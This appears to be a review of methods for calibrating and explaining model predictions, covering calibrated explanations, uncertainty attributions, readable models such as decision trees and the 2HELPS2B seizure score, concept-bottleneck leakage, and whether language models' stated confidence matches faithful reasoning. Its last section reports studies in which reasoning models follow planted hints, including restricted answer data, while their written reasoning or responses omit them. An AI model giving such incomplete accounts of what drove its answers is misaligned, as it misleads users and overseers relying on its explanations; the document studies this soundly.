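Unlike Shapley values, the weights don't add up to the prediction, because each measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. The method can also change two or three features together to measure their joint effect.

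In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a calibrated probability of diabetes of about 0.6. High glucose has a weight of 0.11, while age and number of pregnancies each lower the probability by about 0.07. The interval for blood pressure includes zero, so it is unclear whether blood pressure affects the prediction.

These intervals treat the combined probability of the actual case as exact. If the applicant's 0.65 could also be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.75, the weight for owning a home could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.30.

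### Stability and speed

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets with two possible outcomes, using random forests and XGBoost. They explained 20 cases from each dataset 30 times, changing only the random seed. The weight of the most influential feature was practically identical each time. This is unsurprising because, unlike LIME, the method doesn't randomly sample altered copies of each case.

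They then drew new training and calibration data and retrained the model before each of the 30 runs. The variance of the top weight averaged 0.012 for random forests and 0.015 for XGBoost, compared with 0.016 for the models' own probabilities. They conclude that the method is fairly robust because its weights vary about as much as the predictions do.

However, the variance for random forests on the diabetes data was 0.015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. The example patient's largest weight was only 0.11, so retraining on another sample could easily change which feature ranks first. The experiment didn't measure how often the new weights fell inside the original intervals.

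A faster version scrambles each feature's values in the calibration data once, in advance, instead of altering each new case. For each scrambled feature, it fits a separate Venn-Abers calibrator to the resulting scores. The feature's weight is the difference between the new case's probability under the ordinary calibrator and under the one fitted to the scrambled data. On the same 25 datasets, this reduced the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds, but the faster version does not produce the conditions or alternative rules.

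It also has a more serious drawback. In a two-class problem, the published algorithm uses no information about the new case except its score. Two applicants with the same score will therefore get the same weights, even if one has a low income and the other has heavy debts. The explanation describes all the cases that share a score and can't show what was different about either applicant.

### More classes and numerical predictions

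*Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) extends the method to more than two classes. The most probable class after calibration is coded as 1 and all the others as 0, so the explanation covers why a lesion looks like melanoma rather than anything else, but doesn't distinguish evidence against a mole from evidence against a wart.

*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* covers models that predict a quantity, such as a price. It replaces Venn-Abers prediction with a conformal predictive system, which adds the model's errors on held-out cases to the new prediction to produce a distribution of possible values. The median is the prediction, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval. A variant estimates the probability that the value is below a chosen threshold and applies Venn-Abers prediction to that probability.

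In the paper's main example, the model predicts a price of about $285,000 for a house in California, with an interval from $215,000 to $370,000. The house's northern location lowers the price by about $95,000, with an interval from $30,000 to $180,000. The intervals for the other eight features all include zero.

The interval for each weight mixes ordinary variation in prices with uncertainty about the feature's effect, so we can't conclude from it that those eight features might not matter to the model. The interval comes from the range of prices that the altered house might fetch, and similar houses sell for different prices for many reasons. Even if the model always subtracted exactly $95,000 for a northern location, the interval would still be about $150,000 wide.

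### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee for the prediction depends on exchangeable data. *Conformal Interval Regression (CPS)*, the guide to the calibrated-explanations software, warns that the guarantee doesn't hold if the data drift. Even without drift, a case that the explanation method has altered isn't exchangeable with the held-out cases.

For the clinic's model that uses both features, erasing the ruler from a photo of an asymmetric lesion lowers the predicted probability of malignancy from 0.94 to 0.5. If the model gave 100 held-out lesions a probability of 0.5 and half of them were malignant, Venn-Abers prediction returns an interval from 0.495 to 0.505 for the edited photo. The ruler therefore gets a weight of 0.44 with a very narrow interval, although 94% of such lesions are malignant whether or not the ruler is erased.

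*Calibrated Explanations for Regression* acknowledges that the intervals for weights and alternative rules may lack the guarantees that apply to predictions, because the altered combinations of features may not occur naturally. Löfström and colleagues are less cautious on the software's web page, where they write that calibrating separately for each group, such as men and women, makes the explanation intervals valid within each group. Separate calibration can give this guarantee for predictions, but it doesn't make the altered cases exchangeable with real ones.

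A more basic problem with calling an attribution calibrated is that there is no frequency to check it against. The bank can count how many applicants with a probability of 0.65 repay, but it can't do the same for weights of 0.15, because each weight compares a real applicant with an imaginary one. The bank could compare real homeowners with real tenants, but those groups also differ in other ways. An experiment that changed people's housing could measure its effect on repayment, but the bank would then learn about people rather than about the model.

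### Intervals for sampling error

An interval that describes only the error in computing an explanation is easier to test. LIME and the usual version of SHAP query the model on a random sample of altered copies of the input, so another run can give different attributions. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) develops Bayesian versions of both methods that estimate the size of this variation.

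Their versions treat the model's output on each altered copy as a weighted sum of the features plus a random error, and allow larger errors for copies further from the original. Each feature gets a range of plausible weights, centred on the value that LIME or SHAP would give. With 100 copies, the ranges for a defendant's features might overlap too much to show which feature matters most, but 2,000 copies may be enough to put one clearly first.

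The intervals can be checked against a correct answer here, the attribution that the same method would give with unlimited copies. Slack and colleagues approximated it with 10,000 copies. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, the 95% intervals from 100 copies contained this approximation 91 to 97% of the time for LIME and 88 to 98% for SHAP.

The intervals also help decide how many copies to make. After S trial copies, the number still needed for an interval of width W is approximately

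4s² ÷ [π × (W/z)²] − S,

where s² is the average squared error of the linear model, π is the average weight that the copies get for closeness to the original, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If s² is 0.02, π is 0.5 and S is 200, a width of 0.02 requires about 1,340 more copies. Halving the width requires about 5,950, because the total has to quadruple.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether their measure of error picks out better explanations. They hid the parts of 15 handwritten digits that the explanations ranked as most important, then asked 31 people to name the digits. People made mistakes 30.7% of the time when the researchers chose explanations using this measure, and 25.7% when they used LIME's usual measure of fit. The parts hidden using the new measure therefore mattered slightly more to people trying to recognise the digits, but the network may have used other parts.

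These intervals shrink toward zero as the number of copies grows, even if a linear model describes the prediction badly. The Bayesian versions report that misfit separately. Neither the intervals nor the misfit measure depends on actual outcomes. If a bank's model gives 0.9 to applicants who repay only 65% of the time, the intervals can still be accurate about LIME's explanation of the 0.9. The intervals would also miss the variation between retrained models, which was large in the experiments with Calibrated Explanations.

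### Explaining why a model is uncertain

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for explaining why a model is uncertain. The method looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model confident. It is designed for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. Such a network can be uncertain because similar cases have different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it was trained on too little relevant data (epistemic uncertainty).

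For classification, CLUE measures uncertainty by entropy. With two classes this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Changing pixels directly to reduce the entropy can produce meaningless noise about which the network happens to be confident. CLUE therefore uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code and can generate realistic inputs from such codes. Starting from the code of the original input, it adjusts the code step by step to minimise

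entropy of the prediction + distance from the original input.

The explanation is the set of differences between the original input and the final one. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, CLUE might redraw the lower part to make the digit clear.

To test the method, the researchers needed data whose true uncertainty they knew. They trained a generator on real data, treated it as the source of all further data, and trained a Bayesian network on samples from it. They could then use the generator to check whether each suggested change made the outcome more certain or only made the network more confident. CLUE outperformed the alternatives, and in a user study it helped people predict which new inputs would make the network uncertain. The user study directly tested people's understanding of the model's uncertainty rather than of its answers.

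Several different changes to an input may reduce uncertainty equally well. At the clinic, the model that uses both features gives 0.5 to an asymmetric lesion photographed without a ruler. Adding a ruler would change this to 0.94, and making the lesion symmetric would change it to 0.06. Both changes reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.33, but they lead to opposite diagnoses. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore produces a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a way to summarise them across many inputs. An explanation of uncertainty can also reveal that the model relies on a shortcut, since adding the ruler would make it confident without providing any information about the lesion.

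Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction whenever the network is uncertain, because an uncertain prediction may depend more on chance variation in training than on the input. This argument is persuasive when the network lacks data, but less so for the lesion without a ruler, where the model has plenty of data and predicts 0.5 because its two features conflict. An ordinary attribution would show this conflict clearly.

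An attribution can also divide the uncertainty among the features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the expected prediction in the Shapley formula with entropy, so each feature gets credit for how much it raises or lowers the uncertainty. The calculation for the same lesion uses these values.

| What is known | Probability of malignancy | Entropy in bits |
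|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| asymmetric | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| no ruler | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| asymmetric, no ruler | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Asymmetry lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits if it is added first and raises it by 0.28 bits if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero, as is the missing ruler's. Ordinary Shapley values would be +0.3 for asymmetry and −0.3 for the missing ruler, which explain the uncertainty better. For an asymmetric lesion with a ruler, each feature lowers the entropy by about 0.34 bits.

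Watson and colleagues also provide statistical tests with guaranteed error rates, and report good results on real and simulated data. They suggest using the attributions to detect changes in the data or to decide which missing facts to collect. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) examines how features contribute to conformal prediction intervals.

Deciding what to collect was also the aim of the medical method from 2026 that five blood-cell experts tried out. Wang and colleagues train a network to reconstruct each input from the compressed version that it uses for its prediction. The uncertainty score is the sum over all features of

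reconstruction error × the feature's share of the attribution.

Each term is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from his smoking. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking wasn't enough and that one would need to know how much he smoked.

That is a sensible medical suggestion, but the score doesn't establish it. A large contribution means that the network relied on smoking and reconstructed it badly, and more detail about smoking might not have changed the prediction. The score also doesn't consistently outperform simpler measures. Its correlation with the model's loss was 0.69 on the lung cancer data, about the same as the 0.68 for ordinary entropy, and 0.60 on the colorectal cancer data, compared with 0.70 for entropy.

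## Are models that are readable by design also calibrated?

Readable models aren't automatically calibrated, but some are easy to calibrate without making them harder to read. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of questions and gives the same probability to every case that ends in the same leaf. At the skin clinic, a tree could ask whether the lesion is asymmetric and then whether the photo contains a ruler. A patient who gets 0.94 can see that this probability applies to asymmetric lesions photographed with a ruler, and can ask what fraction of those were malignant.

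The probability in a decision tree's leaf is usually the share of training cases there that had the outcome. This tends to be too extreme because the algorithm chose splits that separate those same cases, and some of them worked partly by chance. For example, a leaf might contain ten borrowers who all repaid, although only 85% of new borrowers who reach that leaf will. Recalculating the share with held-out cases corrects the probability without changing the tree's rules.

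### Decision trees

In Torabian and Urner's theory, a model's level sets should be few and meaningful to a person. To find out what such a model loses, they compared decision trees with three less readable methods on 36 public datasets. Two were Platt scaling and isotonic regression, applied to a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between classes). The third was a probability calibration tree, which can give different probabilities to cases in the same leaf. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method had the best score, counting a tie as a win for each tied method.

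| Method | ECE | Squared error | Classification error | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 21 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| Platt scaling | 7 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Isotonic regression | 14 | 25 | 24 | 28 |
| Probability calibration tree | 26 | 31 | 31 | 32 |

The plain tree had the best ECE more often than Platt scaling or isotonic regression did. It was weaker at ranking, probably because it can't rank cases within a leaf. Torabian and Urner consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for a model people can read.

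The ECE column should be read with some caution because the researchers used 32 bins of equal size and tested on a tenth of each dataset, which left fewer test cases than bins on the four smallest datasets. With one case in a bin, the gap is the distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards extreme predictions. For a borrower with a true 0.8 chance of repaying, the expected gap is 0.32 if the model gives 0.8 and 0.20 if it gives 1. On another calibration measure, which compares each prediction with the ten cases that have the closest scores, the tree was best on 7 datasets and isotonic regression on 9.

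The plain tree did better than the probability calibration tree on 17 datasets and tied with it on the other 19, by a measure that Torabian and Urner devised. But this measure compares each predicted probability with the average outcome in its leaf, so it penalises the calibration tree for giving cases in the same leaf different probabilities, even when they do differ in that way.

A Venn-Abers tree replaces the single probability in each leaf with an interval from Venn-Abers prediction, which is wider where few held-out cases support it. Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023) built such trees in *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*, using 10,000 machine records, 339 of which were failures. Before calibration, the trees' ECE was only 0.012, mostly because failures are rare and the many predictions of no failure were easy. Among cases where a tree predicted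 a failure, the ECE was 0.086, and the trees were clearly overconfident. Venn-Abers prediction reduced that ECE to 0.016, compared with 0.022 for isotonic regression and 0.045 for Platt scaling.

The result is a set of rules that an engineer can read. If the torque is above 67.4 newton metres and the speed is above 1,239 revolutions per minute, the probability of failure is between 0.91 and 1. At higher speeds and moderate torque, the probability of no failure is between 0.98 and 1 if the tool has been in use for at most 201.5 minutes, and between 0.62 and 0.97 if it has been in use for longer. An engineer can see from these intervals that wear makes the prediction less certain, and where more data would help.

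Calibration reduced the share of failures that the trees detected from 64.5% to 59.5%, probably because it lowered the predicted probabilities for some correct but overconfident predictions of failure to below 0.5.

### From points to risk

Hospitals have long used another kind of readable model, the points table. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed one called 2HELPS2B in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. It estimates a patient's risk of having a seizure during an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

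| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

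Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows discharges on the left side of the brain that repeat 2.5 times a second. The patient gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the discharges and one for their speed. A total of 3 means a 50% risk. Without the earlier seizure, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%.

The predicted risks follow the formula σ(total − 3), so each point adds 1 to the logit and multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) checked these risks on 2,111 new patients at six medical centres.

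| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had a seizure, original 5,427 recordings | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had a seizure, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The calibration error, measured as the root-mean-square gap between predicted and observed risk, was 4.0% on the new patients, compared with 2.7% in the original study. This met the researchers' target of less than 5%, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8% to 6.2%. The score slightly underestimated the risk at every total of 1 or more.

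The largest gap is at 2 points, where the table predicts a 27% risk of seizure, but 34% of patients had one in both studies. Because the error appears in both, it is unlikely to be chance, and it probably results from requiring every point to add the same amount to the logit. A hospital could correct it by printing 34% instead of 27%, without changing how doctors count the points.

The simple form barely worsened calibration, but only because the researchers used a method that searches directly for the best whole-number points. Penalised logistic regression, a more conventional method, ranked patients about equally well under the same constraints, but its calibration error was 8.9%. Its error fell to 2.0% without rounding or a limit on the number of findings, but the model then used 21 variables and nobody could have added up the score by hand.

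Both studies checked the risk for each total. A total of 2 can come from as many as 11 combinations of findings, and those combinations may carry different risks.

Doctors can use the score to decide how long to keep recording. When Struck and colleagues calculated it from the first hour of EEG alone, the calibration error was 4.2%. They recommend stopping after that hour if the total is 0, recording for at least 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is higher. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* reports that patients with a total of 0 were monitored for an average of 22.4 hours at one hospital before staff there began using the score.

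### Recalibrating an additive model

The seizure score is a simple additive model. A generalised additive model lets each feature's contribution follow any curve:

logit = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. A graph of each term, together with the baseline β₀, explains the model completely.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. About 8.9% of patients did, which corresponds to a baseline logit of −2.32. The model gave one patient a probability of 0.926, or a logit of 2.53. The six largest terms, all for drugs used in cancer treatment, added 1.54 to the logit, which alone would raise the probability from 0.089 to 0.31. The rest of the increase came from the model's more than 4,000 other terms, so the explanation, though exact,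 is too long for anyone to read in full.

Platt scaling keeps this form. Multiplying the logit by a and adding b gives

(aβ₀ + b) + a f₁(x₁) + a f₂(x₂) + …,

so every graph keeps its shape and only its vertical scale changes. Temperature scaling does the same but has no b, which can be a problem when the outcome is rare. With T = 2, the baseline logit would rise from −2.32 to −1.16. A patient whose terms add up to zero would then get a 24% chance of returning instead of 8.9%. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1.16 would halve the terms and leave the baseline where it was.

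Isotonic regression doesn't keep the contributions additive. Suppose a bank's model has a baseline logit of 0 and adds 1 for a good income and 1 for savings. An applicant with neither gets a probability of 0.50, one with either gets 0.73, and one with both gets 0.88. Isotonic regression might change these to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, which correspond to logits of 0, 0.2 and 2.2. A good income now adds 0.2 for an applicant without savings and 2.0 for one with savings, so no single number describes its contribution.

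The bank can avoid this by explaining the original logit and adding a chart that converts the total into a calibrated probability. Applicants would then read the explanation in two steps, as doctors do with the seizure score.

### The pneumonia case

A model can be readable and calibrated but still dangerous to use. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

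The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A model that used the pattern to decide on admission might therefore have sent home the people who most needed care.

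A calibration check would not have detected this. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of the others, and a model predicted exactly these risks for the two groups. It would be calibrated overall and within each group. Its prediction for patients with asthma would become wrong only once doctors relied on it and stopped sending these patients to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They therefore chose logistic regression for the project, because anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

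Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is again that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

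Reading the model raises such questions but can't settle them. For instance, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model. Deciding which is right requires more data or knowledge of how the hospitals worked. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew, but a harmful pattern that looked plausible could be missed.

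The model can be repaired in several ways. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models, gives patients with asthma an average risk, which it calls a conservative change. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses adding a feature for the care each patient received, and predicts that a retrained model would then show asthma increasing the risk. But doctors deciding on admission would need the risk without intensive care, and few patients with asthma in the data went without it.

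Any of these repairs would probably make the model look worse calibrated on the old records. In the example with made-up rates, an edited model that predicted an 11% risk of death for patients with asthma would overestimate their recorded death rate by six percentage points, because only 5% of them died. Recalibrating on those records, with patients with asthma checked as a group, would restore the dangerous 5% figure. No data exist that could confirm the repair, and hospitals can't ethically withhold treatment to collect them.

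### When the readable part is misleading

In trees, points tables and additive models, people can read the calculation itself. In a concept-bottleneck model, a neural network first scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and a simple final layer then predicts the class from those scores. People can read only the final layer, and they have to trust that the "curved beak" score describes the beak.

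Restricting the evidence a model can use doesn't necessarily harm the calibration of its final output. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026) tested a related design that bases an EEG diagnosis only on selected evidence a person can audit. On three datasets, its ECE was 0.029, 0.117 and 0.018, compared with 0.024, 0.126 and 0.051 for an ordinary linear classifier. The restricted model was better calibrated on two of the three, but its ECE of 0.117 on the second is still large.

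Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* that good calibration of the final answer does not show whether the concepts are reliable. They trained models to sort pictures of coloured shapes into five classes, using ten concepts such as "red" and "small". When training put very little weight on getting the concepts right, the models still chose the correct class 99.6% of the time, but their concept predictions were correct only 51.6% of the time, about as often as coin tosses would be. If such a model gave every answer at least 99% confidence, its ECE would be below 0.01.

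The researchers then combined the concept scores from one model with the final layer of another. Accuracy fell to 20.5%, about chance for five classes. In effect, the scores under the concept names followed a code specific to each model. With full weight on the concepts, agreement rose to 98.5% and swapping did not reduce accuracy.

The same test gave a reassuring result on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. Swapping reduced accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and the concepts matched their labels 95.7% of the time.

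However, the labels in this collection make the test easier than it looks. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that researchers usually give every photo of a species the same majority-vote concept labels. A model can then get all the concepts right by recognising the species and outputting its typical features, even if the beak isn't visible. These labels match the annotations of individual photos only about 82% of the time. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's experiment, a final layer that received the labelled concepts named the species correctly 99.5% of the time, which suggests that they used majority-vote labels. When Saralajew and colleagues used the labels for individual photos, the best classifier named the species correctly only 37.5% of the time.

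That figure is only an approximate limit, because a single person labelled each photo and made mistakes. But concept-bottleneck models often exceed 70%, so they probably use information that the named concepts don't contain. Researchers call this leakage. To find its source, Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the photo. The accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, which suggests that much of the extra information comes from outside those patches.

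Leakage can also bypass the scores. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, store a list of numbers for each concept as well as the score that people see. One such model identified the species correctly 67.5% of the time, but a classifier that used only that model's visible scores was right 52.2% of the time.

A low leakage figure can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept-bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

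Some researchers defend leakage. Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model may need extra information to be accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is reasonable if the aim is a good prediction, but anyone reading the concepts should then know that they are only part of the reason for the prediction.

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) measured the calibration of concept scores separately from that of the final answer, and found that concept calibration varied considerably between designs. But even a calibrated concept score may not be based on the concept it names. Suppose a model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.8 whenever it recognises a certain group of species, and 80% of those photos show a curved beak. The score is calibrated, although the model may never have used the beak.

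Prototype models have a similar weakness. They compare parts of a picture with examples from training, so the explanation might be that this wing resembles that one. The comparison usually happens late in the network, where the features for one location can contain information from most of the picture, so a map may highlight the wing when the evidence came from the head. Saralajew and colleagues note that some training methods encourage the features to stay local but don't guarantee it.

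Even when a model's features are strictly local, its concept scores can depend on the wrong part of the image. When models were trained on species-level labels, the patch that most influenced a concept score was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the models used the head to identify the species. Training on labels for individual photos changed these figures to 59% and 46%.

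In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept described. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone who corrects the "curved beak" score after looking at the beak is therefore changing a number that the model may have learned to use as evidence about the whole bird.

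## When a language model states a confidence and a reason, does one vouch for the other?

A language model's stated confidence can match how often it is right even when the reason it writes leaves out what determined the answer. A model can also give a reason that includes what determined the answer while its confidence is poorly calibrated. Confidence and reasons therefore need separate tests. The few studies that have measured both in the same models found weak or inconsistent links between them.

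### Testing the two outputs

A researcher can measure a language model's confidence by reading off the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, asking it for a percentage, or sampling many responses and counting how often they agree. In each case, the researcher tests calibration by comparing the confidence with the share of answers that are correct, but the results can differ widely between methods.

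Word probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is right in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering. The model usually reaches its answer during these steps, so it gives the final words a high probability whether or not they are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 for such probabilities in a model that was right 63% of the time, which is about what one would expect if every answer got a probability of 99%.

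Researchers test a model's written reason by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Many add a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a faithful reason should mention the remark. This tests for only one possible influence, so a model that always disclosed such hints could still leave out other influences on its answers.

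Some papers use "faithful" for a different comparison. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares how decisively each reasoning step is worded (D) with an estimate of the model's internal confidence in that step (C). The score is 1 − |D − C|, so a step with a decisiveness of 0.95 and an estimated confidence of 0.6 scores 0.65. A model could score 1 on every step even if its internal confidence was wrong and its reasons omitted what decided the answer.

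### A calibrated confidence with an unfaithful reason

Suppose a language model answers 100 four-option medical questions, and each question comes with a colleague's suggestion. The colleague is right 80% of the time. The model has no useful knowledge of its own, so it always follows the suggestion and states 80% confidence. Its written reasons discuss the patients' symptoms and never mention the colleague.

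The model gets 80 answers right, so it is calibrated. But without the suggestions it would guess, and about three quarters of its answers would change, so its reasons are unfaithful. Changing the stated confidence, the reason, or both gives the other three combinations of calibration and faithfulness.

| Stated confidence | Reason gives the colleague's suggestion as the basis | Reason mentions only symptoms |
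|---|---|---|
| 80% | calibrated, faithful | calibrated, unfaithful |
| 99% | overconfident, faithful | overconfident, unfaithful |

A doctor can cope with overconfidence fairly easily if the reason is faithful, by looking up the colleague's record and ignoring the 99%. The calibrated model with the unfaithful reason is harder to deal with, because the doctor may treat the colleague and the model as two independent opinions. If they were independent, each right 80% of the time and with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be 98% likely to be correct. Here it is only 80% likely, because the model repeats the colleague. If a new colleague is right only half the time, the model may still state 80% confidence, and its reasons won't show the doctor that anything has changed.

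The example assumes that the model's confidence reflects the colleague's reliability. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, a suggestion from a source that is right with probability r should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

ln(3r ÷ (1 − r)).

For r = 0.8 this is about 2.5, which raises a model's confidence from chance (25%) to 80%. For r = 0.25 it is zero, because the source is no more accurate than chance, and for lower values of r it is negative.

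Small reasoning models can be swayed by a suggested answer even when told its source is unreliable. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) sampled hundreds of responses to each question with and without a suggested answer. They told two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, that the suggestion came from a predictor that was right 25% or even 0% of the time. Both models still chose the suggested answer substantially more often than they did without the suggestion. Confidence based on agreement between samples would therefore rise without any evidence. In a related test, a suggestion from the user's dog had nearly the same average effect as one from a friend. These models have only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may take better account of the source.

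### Do reasoning models disclose the hints they use?

The best-known test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025). When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Models switched to that option after a written hint in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

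DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge can make a large difference. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" found it in 97.3%. Many of the models presumably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own.

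Models also disclose more in their reasoning than in their final responses. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the response would therefore get a much less complete explanation.

In a real case similar to the medical example, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025, *Unspoken Hints*) gave GPT-4o, an older model, problems from a difficult mathematics competition and included the correct answer in a line marked as restricted data. The model's accuracy rose from 18% to 71%, but its reasoning acknowledged the hint only 3% of the time. The researchers didn't ask for a confidence, but if the model had given 71% for each answer, it would have been calibrated even though its reasons almost never showed where the answers came from.

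Disclosure was more common when using the hint took some work. Gemini 2 Flash never mentioned a professor's correct answer when the hint stated it outright, but mentioned it 78% of the time when the hint gave an arithmetic expression to evaluate. Having to evaluate the expression probably brought it into the model's written steps.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible in some cases. A professor's opinion might prompt a model to re-examine an option, find a sound argument for it and rely on that argument. The stated reason would be incomplete but would still describe part of what produced the answer. The objection is weaker for the competition problems, only 18% of which GPT-4o could solve without help. For most of the rest, the written derivation can't be what led to the answer.

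### Does longer reasoning improve the stated confidence?

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in other models. But across questions at four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions became harder.

Varying how much a single model reasons isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models, which also differ in other ways. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it estimated how confident experts were in statements about the climate. On average, its estimates were 6 percentage points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning (a few hundred words). This test compares the model with expert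 judgement rather than with outcomes, so it measures something slightly different from calibration.

*Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) takes another approach, asking for a confidence before and after the model solves a problem. The later confidence was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (its AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.695). Confidence changed little on simple factual questions.

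*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more cautious on tasks with several correct solutions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) asked models to examine their own reasoning critically, which generally improved calibration but made Claude more overconfident.

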